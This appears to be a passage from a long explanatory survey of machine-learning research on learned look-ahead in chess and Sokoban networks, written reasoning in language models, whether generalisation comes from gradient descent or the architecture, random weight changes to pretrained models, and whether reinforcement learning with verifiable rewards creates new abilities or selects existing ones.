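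### Looking ahead inside a chess network

A network may do something like search internally even when the program running it does no search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the Leela network that proposes moves. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

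The researchers ran the network on a puzzle, and then on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. Next they reran the original puzzle, but replaced the network's internal numbers for one square with those from the altered board. If this made the network much less likely to find the right move, the original numbers must have carried information it needed.

The square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing that square's numbers in the middle of the network cut the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read White's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time,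 compared with 15% for the same network with random weights.

So the network uses information about future moves, at least in difficult puzzles of this kind. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, and they would call it search only if it did.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that in 609 puzzles with two promising lines, interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. The network therefore seems to consider more than one possibility. Cruz also found faint traces of White's fourth move. Considering two lines isn't yet a search in the sense used here, because the network could assess them side by side without the result for one affecting whether it considers the other.

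It also doesn't always use what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the right move partway through but ended up choosing a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers tended to shift the choice towards safer moves and away from sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers weakened this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

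Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning from a position. When the researchers compared its estimates after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, the correct move had the higher estimate in 97% of these puzzles. So a very small run-time search that tried both moves would nearly always have preferred the correct one, making it more reliable than the network's internal process.

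*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in a newer version of Leela's network. In one position White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and preferred another check, at 35.8%. A search that looked just one move ahead would have found the mate. The researchers traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence. They also found that it handles candidate moves along largely separate internal pathways, which looks more like weighing several moves at once than exploring a tree.

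### Plans for pushing boxes

Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches, so it may have learned to look ahead by imitating them. Experiments on Sokoban avoid this problem. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The networks in these experiments learned only from rewards, with no search results to imitate and no built-in model of what their moves would do. They are recurrent, with three layers that run three times before each move.

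Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to decode from the network's internal state the direction in which it planned to push a box from each square. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets, often before the player had moved. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some cases the network began planning a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers changed the internal plan, the network's behaviour changed too. They compare the process to a search that works from both ends in parallel.

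Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a very similar network and could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they altered the plan at a square, the box moved accordingly about half the time. Many of the failures were changes that would have got a box stuck, which the network tended not to follow.

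But they doubted that it was searching. They counted a process as search only if it generated several plans, predicted how well each would turn out and chose the best. They found no sign that the network assigned values to alternative plans, and the levels where extra time helped it were not the ones where A* had to explore more positions. They had low confidence in this conclusion because the network could be searching in a way their tests missed.

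Dropping a blocked route and building another is a search by the definition used here if the block causes the change. The cases Bush and colleagues describe look like that, though it would take more interventions to be sure. Vendrov would most expect an exception in Sokoban, because the mazes vary and the network is recurrent. So these results show that training can produce something close to a search without a teacher that searches, but they provide little evidence about whether it does so in an ordinary transformer.

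The Sokoban network also does better with more time. Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps at the start of each level, and its success rate rose by 4.7%. It had even learned to gain time by walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo, although each step carried a small penalty. Its plans changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. So a system can benefit from extra time to compute even when researchers find no evidence that it compares alternatives.

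### Reasoning in writing

Language models that write out long chains of reasoning also do better with more time, and they get around the limit that worried Byrnes. Each new word requires another pass through the network, with everything written so far as input. A model with 96 layers that writes a thousand words can carry out up to 96,000 steps in sequence, one per layer for each word, instead of 96, as long as the intermediate results pass through the written words.

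Some of this writing is clearly run-time search. Suppose a model has to find two numbers with a sum of 20 and a product of 96. It might try 10 and 10, get 100, which is too large, then move the numbers apart to 9 and 11, get 99, and finally reach 8 and 12. Each result guides the next attempt. But the model could also write, at about the same length and without searching, that the numbers are 10 plus and minus the square root of 100 − 96, which gives 8 and 12. A long chain of reasoning therefore does not by itself show that a model is searching.

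Millidge regards prompting a model to reason step by step as a way to get a very basic form of direct optimization from an amortized system. Bush and colleagues compare the plan revisions in Sokoban with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, sometimes corrects mistakes in its own reasoning. If the correction actually leads to the model's next attempt, this is search under the definition used here.

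The written words could also be misleading, because a model might reach an answer early and then write out attempts that don't affect it. Leela's network shows that a solution can be present in a network without determining its output. To check, researchers could adapt the methods from Sokoban by changing a written verdict from "too large" to "too small" and seeing whether the model's next attempt moves the other way.

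Being able to search in writing doesn't guarantee good results either. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reports that no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. Yet the much smaller network of Ruoss and colleagues had reached grandmaster level against people without writing anything. One likely reason is that written search depends on how well the model judges each position, just as AlphaZero's search depends on its network. Language models may also lose track of the pieces over a long text.

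If a language model solves an unfamiliar problem immediately, or by writing out a calculation that leads straight to the answer, that supports the view that trained networks are general without searching at run time. If it succeeds only by trying things, checking them and backing up, that supports the view that general capability needs learned representations together with search. The same model can do both, so whether search is needed may depend on the problem. DeepMind's engineers programmed AlphaZero's search procedure, but when a language model searches in writing, the same weights that produce its immediate answers also determine what it tries, how it checks the results and when it stops.

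## Whether generalization comes from the search procedure or from the space searched

Usually many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data, and some do much better than others on new data. Gradient descent tends to find settings that do well on new data. This could be because of how it searches, or because most of the settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, in which case almost any method that finds a fit would work.

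Researchers test whether generalisation depends on the search procedure by using guess and check. They draw every weight of a network at random and discard the network unless it gets all the training examples right. They then test the networks that fit on new examples. No guess depends on the results of earlier ones, so this isn't a search in the sense used here. If guess and check generalises as well as gradient descent, then searching makes learning faster but doesn't improve generalisation.

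### Guess and check

Blind guessing could work in the toy world if some labellings were much more likely to be drawn than others. Imagine that labellings of the 12 objects are written on cards, and the learner draws cards at random until one fits the four examples. With one card for each of the 4,096 labellings, 256 cards fit and only one of them has the trainer's class. If each of the 36 slot rules instead has 10,000 cards and every other labelling has one, the fitting cards include 10,000 with the trainer's class and 255 with wrong labellings. The learner is then right about 98% of the time. It can still express every labelling and tries them in no particular order, so all of its bias comes from the number of cards for each labelling.

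Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. According to the volume hypothesis, the settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up far more of the space of possible settings than those that fit but generalise badly. Chiang and colleagues found evidence for this in 2023 by comparing networks found by guess and check with networks trained by gradient descent. When both kinds fitted the training data about equally well by the researchers' measure, they also did about equally well on new data. The researchers concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, meaning the network's layers and the operations they perform.

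*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, a wider range than usual. The wider range doesn't affect guess and check, because in networks of this type, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies both output scores by the same number, so the larger score stays larger.

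Gradient descent almost stops once the correct answer's score is far above the others. In a network with four layers, multiplying every weight by five multiplies the scores by 5⁴, or 625. A lead of 0.1 becomes a lead of 62.5, and the slope of the error, which drives each step, falls from about 0.5 to less than 10⁻²⁷. Training then stops at a network that only just separates the examples.

Peleg and Hein used 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens and collected 2,000 networks from gradient descent and 2,000 from guess and check. With the wide range of starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed near 82.8%.

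Tossing a coin would give about 50%, so in this task the architecture accounts for the rise to 83%, and gradient descent removes nearly four fifths of the remaining errors. The task is tiny because guessing takes so long. Coin tosses would get 16 labels right about once in 65,000 tries, and 100 labels about once in 10³⁰. Fitting a network of useful size therefore requires something like gradient descent, however much it adds to generalisation.

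### What random networks compute

It is still surprising that a random network that happens to fit 16 images gets 83% of new ones right. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in untrained networks with random weights. They gave each network a grid of inputs and treated the outputs as a picture. They measured how complicated the picture was, for example by how rapidly it varied and how much a compression program could shrink it.

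Most modern networks use ReLU units or similar ones. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks of these units with random weights nearly always produced simple pictures. They can represent complicated pictures too, but only with finely adjusted weights, which random draws rarely produce. Solomonoff's ideal learner favors short programs by design, and the architecture of these networks gives them a similar bias toward simple functions.

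Not all networks have this preference. With other units, such as sine waves, the pictures quickly became more complicated as the networks got deeper or their weights larger. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do, also made the pictures more complicated. Two other standard parts of a transformer made them simpler: layer normalisation, which rescales the signals, and residual connections, which let signals skip a layer. Overall, transformers with random weights produced simple sequences.

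Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. With random weights, it produced pictures that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it did not generalise. This is strong evidence that the space matters, because the usual search procedure wasn't enough to produce generalisation here.

A preference for simple functions isn't always an advantage. Teney and colleagues report that shifting the bias towards complexity can help networks learn functions such as modular arithmetic, which the 113-hour clock requires. They also point out that popular architectures suit common problems because researchers have spent years settling on ones that work. The space therefore suits these problems partly because people chose it, as critics of the search view would expect.

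### Wider and deeper networks

If generalization comes mainly from the space searched, then enlarging that space should affect guess and check the same way it affects gradient descent. Peleg and Hein tested this by making networks wider (more units per layer) and deeper (more layers). Extra width improved generalization with gradient descent but made little difference with guess and check, so they attribute the improvement to gradient descent. Generalization got worse with extra depth, to a similar degree for both methods, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. Depth often helps in practice, and they don't claim that it always hurts.

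Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, chose a problem simple enough for proofs. The learner has partial information about a table of numbers and has to recover the rest. The table has low rank, which means that all its rows are mixtures of a few patterns. In this table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the first:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
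| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |

A learner that sees only the top row and left column of the table can work out the other four numbers if it assumes the table has rank one. Without that assumption, those four numbers could be anything. The networks in this study represent the table as a product of matrices. Depth is the number of matrices, and width is the size of the ones in the middle. Even the narrowest of these networks can represent every possible table, so any preference for low rank must come from something other than a limit on what the networks can represent.

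Alexander and colleagues proved that, for several types of unit, guess and check gets worse as the width grows and eventually does no better than a single random network chosen without using the data. Roughly speaking, each number in the table is a sum of many small random products, and the more products there are, the closer the numbers are to being independent. Once they are independent, knowing five of them doesn't help predict the other four. Earlier theorems showed that gradient descent does well on such problems, so the search procedure provably matters here.

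Increasing depth, by contrast, improves guess and check until it is perfect, provided the network only multiplies its matrices and the random weights have a suitable scale. A product of many random matrices usually stretches one direction far more than any other, so it is close to rank one. A deep network's random guesses therefore already resemble the target table.

This conflicts with what Peleg and Hein found when they added layers, but they used a different task and different networks. Neither the search procedure nor the architecture explains generalization in every case. Blind guessing works when the space happens to be full of rules like the right one. Otherwise, the procedure has to favor such rules.

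### Random changes to a pretrained model

Pretraining on text may move a language model to a part of the space where good settings are much more common. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this with a procedure they call RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, and add small random numbers to all the weights in each copy.
2. Give every copy the same 200 training problems, and score its answers.
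3. Keep the 50 best copies, and let them vote on the answer to each new problem.

This is guess and check with a vote at the end. Gan and Isola tried it on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and gave the other training methods the same amount of computation. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies also add random numbers to the weights, but then move towards the changes that scored well and repeat. These are the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights:

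| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Reaction types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 82.9% | 60.6% | 27.2% |
| PPO | 69.0% | 88.4% | 63.1% | 40.2% |
| GRPO | 68.5% | 87.0% | 63.5% | 51.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 71.0% | 87.2% | 69.9% | 45.2% |
| RandOpt | 85.0% | 89.5% | 73.7% | 43.0% |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and the last column is for classifying chemical reactions. The comparison favours RandOpt because it had 50 votes on each problem, while the other methods had one answer. When Gan and Isola gave the other methods 50 votes as well, those methods reached about 79% on Countdown.

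Model size made a large difference. When a model with 0.5 billion weights was randomly changed in 500 ways, none of the resulting models did as well as the original on GSM8K. For a model with 32 billion weights, 64% did as well or better. Gan and Isola call the region around such a model's weights a thicket, because it is dense with models that are better at some task. Most of these models are specialists, since the changes that help most with one task tend to hurt others. RandOpt barely improved models without pretraining.

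A much smaller experiment suggests that varied training data helps a thicket form. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves, then changed its weights at random and looked for versions that continued a straight line well. After training on many kinds of curve, including waves, lines and steps, the changed versions produced many different continuations, some of them good. Without training, random changes produced no good continuations. After training only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect, so there was little left to improve. Gan and Isola leave open whether varied data also causes thickets in language models.

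They conclude that finding a good representation may take a structured search, but that once a model has one, it doesn't matter much which method adapts it. That would support the view that most of the intelligence comes from the space searched.

### Are there really experts nearby?

The scores in the table don't show that the changed models reason better. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola found that 19 percentage points of RandOpt's gain came from problems the original model had solved but written up in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

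Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score. For each version of the model, they added a fixed random number to each score, so one version might always lean slightly towards "so" and another towards "therefore". They selected the best versions and combined their answers by voting, as RandOpt does. With 1,000 versions, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing the weights raised it to 74.7%. In a larger comparison with 5,000 versions, the two methods did about equally well on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

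Asking the unchanged model many times and taking the most common answer scored 92.1% on Countdown, slightly more than RandOpt's 91.7% in the same tests. Gan and Isola had reported 66.8% for voting with this model. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but such a large gap suggests the original baseline was badly tuned.

Selection mattered more for weaker models, though it didn't always make them experts. On the reaction types, RandOpt raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights to 24.9%, largely by making it name the most common type for 76% of the reactions. The model would have scored 31.9% if it had named that type every time.

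So RandOpt works, but it is weak evidence that the surrounding weights contain better ways to reason. Dufour and colleagues don't rule that out, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the densest thickets at 32 billion. But if varied answers and a vote are enough to produce the improvement, the original model could already solve many of these problems, but not reliably.

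### When a constant push is enough

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied what further training adds to a pretrained model. They adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks and nine behaviours, such as answering in a certain language. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. They then split the effect of the addition into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies.

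The constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on the tasks. Without it, the models still kept 61%, or as much as 84% when the researchers removed it in a different way. So the constant part is usually sufficient but often not necessary.

Next they trained only a constant shift, one list of numbers per layer that the model adds to its internal state for every input. Average accuracy on the tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift had about 40,000 adjustable numbers and LoRA had 9.2 million. A constant can't distinguish one question from another, so the frozen model must already have been able to do that. Gröger and colleagues say, in Aristotle's terms, that the model has the expertise in potentiality and the shift makes it actual.

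They also found cases where the expertise was missing. For an arbitrary letter cipher or lookup table, which pretraining could not have taught, LoRA's constant part kept less of the improvement (74%). The clearest case comes from versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens (pieces of text), LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but a constant shift worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift worked for 38 to 41. So the same kind of fine-tuning taught the model something new early in pretraining, but later mostly brought out abilities it already had.

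Gröger and colleagues use this to explain thickets. Some shifts still work when their size or direction changes a lot, and others have to be nearly exact. A random change should find an ability more easily if many shifts produce it. They tested this with a smaller version of RandOpt that tried 300 changes at several noise scales. For GSM8K it found at least one improvement in 12 of the 18 models. Among the nine behaviours, it found none in the quarter of cases with the narrowest range of working shifts, but it succeeded in 17% of the quarter with the widest. It failed in every model for the three behaviours with the narrowest ranges, although gradient descent had trained a shift for each of them. (Shifts with narrow ranges also tended to work less well.)

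A larger random search might have found these too, since Gan and Isola tried up to 5,000 changes. Width can't explain everything. The shifts typically kept half of their effect when rotated by up to 50 degrees, but a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always close to 90 degrees from any given direction. If random changes to the weights pushed equally in all directions, they would almost never come within 50 degrees of the trained shift. So either they push more in some directions than in others, or quite different shifts also work.

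Still, the failures limit how far Gan and Isola's conclusion applies. Random changes can fail to find an ability that gradient descent finds in the same model, so the search procedure can still matter after pretraining.

### Fixed features and learned features

A constant shift uses features that the model already has. It is also possible for a network to learn a whole task from random starting weights with hardly any change to its features. Suppose that training changes the starting weights θ₀ by a small amount δ. The output for an input x is then approximately

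f(x, θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · δ

where ∇f(x, θ₀) lists how strongly the output for x responds to each weight. These responses act as the network's features, and they depend only on the starting weights. Training just decides how much of each to use. With squared errors, that is the least-squares problem again, with more inputs, and a formula gives the answer. In this regime a network learns from examples without needing to search, and its representation is whatever it started with.

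A single unit that computes a × max(0, x − b) shows where the approximation fails. Its output is zero up to b and then rises with slope a. Suppose it starts with a = 1 and b = 0. A small change to a adds a ramp that begins at 0, and in the approximation a small change to b adds a step at 0. No mixture of the two has a bend at 3. To produce that bend, training has to learn a new feature by moving b from 0 to 3, which is too far for the approximation to hold.

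A very wide network might not need to do this, because another unit may already have a bend near 3. This is roughly why very wide networks can keep their features nearly fixed, if their starting weights have a suitable scale. But for data such as photographs, there are far too many potentially useful features for a network to start with all of them.

The network that learned addition modulo 113 learned its features, since random weights don't place 113 numbers on circles. Its training therefore searched for a representation as well as a way to use it.

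Dufour and colleagues tested the approximation directly in pretrained language models by adding random numbers to the weights and looking at where this changed the model's top choice for the next word. The approximation predicted 89.7% of these changes at the noise scale of their main experiments, but only 25.3% at six times that scale. Gan and Isola had measured the density of their thickets at five times the scale of those main experiments, where the approximation is probably poor, so their measurements may include changes to how the model computes its answers. Random changes differ from training, however, so they can't show how far ordinary fine-tuning alters a model's features.

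These results are consistent with the view that pretraining builds most of the features and later training mainly uses them. If so, the search for a representation happens mostly during pretraining, and studies that begin with a finished model will miss it.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Guess-and-check studies compare networks by their answers to new inputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose answers match on every input but which came from different kinds of search.

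The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking the position of each point and returning its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the program made new ones by altering the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes adding units. Visitors didn't need a particular goal. If an egg started to look like a teapot, a visitor could try to breed teapots instead. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull.

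Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into regular layers. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to return the same colour at every point. The pictures from the two networks look identical.

The networks are very different inside. The original represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and uses the same information for both sides. Changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, and the picture is still a skull. The copy has no symmetrical features until its output layer, and changing any of its weights only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the original's organisation unified and factored, because it represents each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart. They call the copy's fractured and entangled. They also checked whether the copy looked disorganised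 only because they had examined its units and weights one at a time. It still looked disorganised when they examined combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions.

The copy was trained on every point in the picture, so there were no new inputs on which it could do worse. Its disorganisation matters only for what it could learn or produce next. Lenat had the same concern when he rebuilt EURISKO's language so that small changes would usually produce something meaningful. Small changes to the original skull network usually do, unlike changes to the copy, although both sets of weights fit the same layers. So even if every method that fits the data gave equally good answers, the choice of method could still affect what the network can learn afterwards.

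It is harder to tell which part of Picbreeder's method made the difference. Picbreeder had no fixed goal, its networks grew from smaller ones, and people chose the parents, probably preferring pictures that looked like real things. The copy only had to match colours, so nothing rewarded it for representing symmetry. Kumar and colleagues expect methods other than gradient descent to produce similar disorganisation when given a single fixed target, and they suggest that gradient descent might do better if it were used to search for novelty.

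Later work has started to separate these possibilities. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection, so the architecture is partly responsible. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests whether this organisation matters for later learning by training networks back and forth between variations of a picture, and reports that well-organised networks forget less. The variations included an arbitrary X that doesn't fit the skull network's organisation, to check that the advantage depends on the match between the old representation and the new task.

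We don't yet know whether large language models are more like the original or the copy. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, released in 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered correctly all three times. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9, which suggests it had no single method for adding. Such mistakes have become rarer in larger models, but Kumar and colleagues argue that a model could give right answers everywhere and still be disorganised inside, like the copy of the skull. If so, more right answers wouldn't settle the question. A better test would be to teach a model a faster way to do arithmetic in calculus problems, then see whether it also uses it in physics.

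## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or selects existing ones

The experiments with random changes and constant shifts suggested that a pretrained language model can already do many things that it usually gets wrong. AI companies use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming, but it may only make a model more likely to give right answers that it could already produce, rather than teach it to solve new kinds of problem. If so, the difficult part of the learning happened during pretraining.

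### Sampling, marking and adjusting

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the simplest case it starts with a base model, which is a language model after pretraining on text and before any reinforcement learning. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning. It picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ.
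2. A verifier gives each answer a mark of 1 or 0. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the program on a set of tests. It usually ignores the reasoning.
3. The training procedure compares each mark with the average mark for that problem.
4. It changes the weights so that answers with above-average marks become more probable and the others less probable.

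In GRPO, the version that most of the studies below used, the push on an answer with mark r is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average mark and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two of them pass. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every mark equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

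Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a search by the definition used here, since the results of one round change what the model generates in the next. But the model has to generate every candidate answer itself, so it can only be rewarded for answers it already has some chance of generating. This is the main theoretical argument that RLVR selects existing abilities. The argument is incomplete because the same weights produce the answers to every problem, so training on problems that a model sometimes solves can also change its answers to problems it has never solved.

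### Letting the base model try again

To find out what a model could do before training, researchers let it make many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a whole benchmark is the average over its problems. Imagine a base model that solves every problem 2% of the time, and a trained model that solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the rest never:

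| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model can solve nearly twice as many of the problems if given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to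 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest school-level questions, which the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess would rarely pass all the tests.

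They concluded that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers probabilities similar to those of the answers it tends to write itself. That second check used only two problems, so it is weak evidence that all of the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. The evidence that training narrowed the range of problems these models could solve is much stronger.

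Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote. The distilled model performed well above its base model however many attempts both had. So further training can extend the range of problems a model can solve when the solutions come from a stronger model.

### Choosing better answers without training

If RLVR only makes a model favour its better answers, a different way of choosing answers might work as well without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They aimed to sample each complete answer with a probability proportional to pᵅ, where p is its probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

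Because the rule applies to complete answers, it can change which next word is most likely. Suppose the first word "so" has a probability of 60% and leads to twelve different answers, each with an overall probability of 5%, while "therefore" has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same answer. Applying the fourth power to the first word alone would pick "so" 84% of the time, but applying it to complete answers picks "therefore" 99.7% of the time. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), explains that the method favours words that lead to a few highly probable continuations over words that lead to many mediocre ones.

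Nobody can list all the possible answers, so Karan and Du's program approximates the rule. It rewrites part of an answer, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions, and uses the comparison to choose which to continue from. This is a run-time search that uses the model's own probabilities instead of a verifier. Karan and Du report that single answers chosen this way were about as good as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

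The method gave little or no improvement in a later test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a base model with 4 billion weights on competition problems. On the 30 problems from 2025, the method scored 13.75%, while always taking the most probable next word scored 13.33%. On 90 older problems, the method scored 10.00% and the simpler approach 11.11%. The method also nearly doubled the share of responses that never reached a final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%. These are small tests of one model, so they don't refute the original result, but they suggest that better sampling is not a reliable substitute for training. Even when the method matches a trained model's score, the two may solve different problems.

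### Making every step more reliable

Selecting among existing skills can still greatly change what a model can solve. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves the problem 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step, it solves the problem 35% of the time.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) think this is how RLVR produces new abilities. They invented four kinds of calculation that the models were unlikely to have seen before. In one, each item is a row of three letters, and combining two items adds the letters' positions in the alphabet (A = 0, wrapping around after Z), so A, C, Z and B, B, C make B, D, B. They trained the models with RLVR on single operations only, then tested them on problems that needed two to five.

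Before training, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Success on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps. Every training problem had only one step, so the models can't have learned complete solutions to longer problems from their rewards.

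But 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, so they don't prove that the model couldn't solve the problem. In the example with ten steps, a model with a success rate of 0.6% has a 54% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 99.8% chance in 1,024. A researcher who stopped at 128 could therefore conclude that training had created a new ability, when more attempts would have shown that the base model already had it.

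The same experiment offers a possible reason for the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed. RLVR maximises the average score, so it can improve some skills while making others worse. Wang and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models improved a lot on operations they had been bad at but got worse at some they had already mastered. These losses were much smaller in Qwen models.

### Combining skills

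Multiplying the success rates assumes that a model can combine the steps. A model that can do every step might still fail to use them at the right points. But most of Wang and colleagues' models had already been trained to follow instructions, and their training had probably included many multi-step calculations.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, separately and withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could use what they had learned in new settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a related gain with ordinary problems joined so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. A 4-billion-weight model trained on pairs of problems solved 69% of the chains of three, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems.

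Other researchers got less encouraging results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often reached more than 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned to handle problems with three to five parts, while models that had seen no such examples did not improve, although they had the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this directly conflicts with Yuan's result.

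How a problem combines the skills also affects how well models learn to solve it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models learning the number game Countdown. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on, and to group the sums in ways they had never practised. They mastered calculations that split into two similar halves earlier than long one-sided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the one-sided ones.

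Qu suspected that results differ because models start with different chances of producing a complete solution. To test this, Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and then G gives 12134. Each test problem used two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu first trained copies of small language models on different examples, then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 150 new problems two of the models solved within 64 attempts:

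| Examples seen beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B, before → after | Gemma-3-1B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| F alone | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% |
| F and G separately, plus 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% |
| F and G separately, plus 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% |

After separate practice, both models carried out F and G almost perfectly, but neither solved a single test problem. Reinforcement learning then helped Gemma but not Qwen. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, which was enough for the rewards to improve the model.

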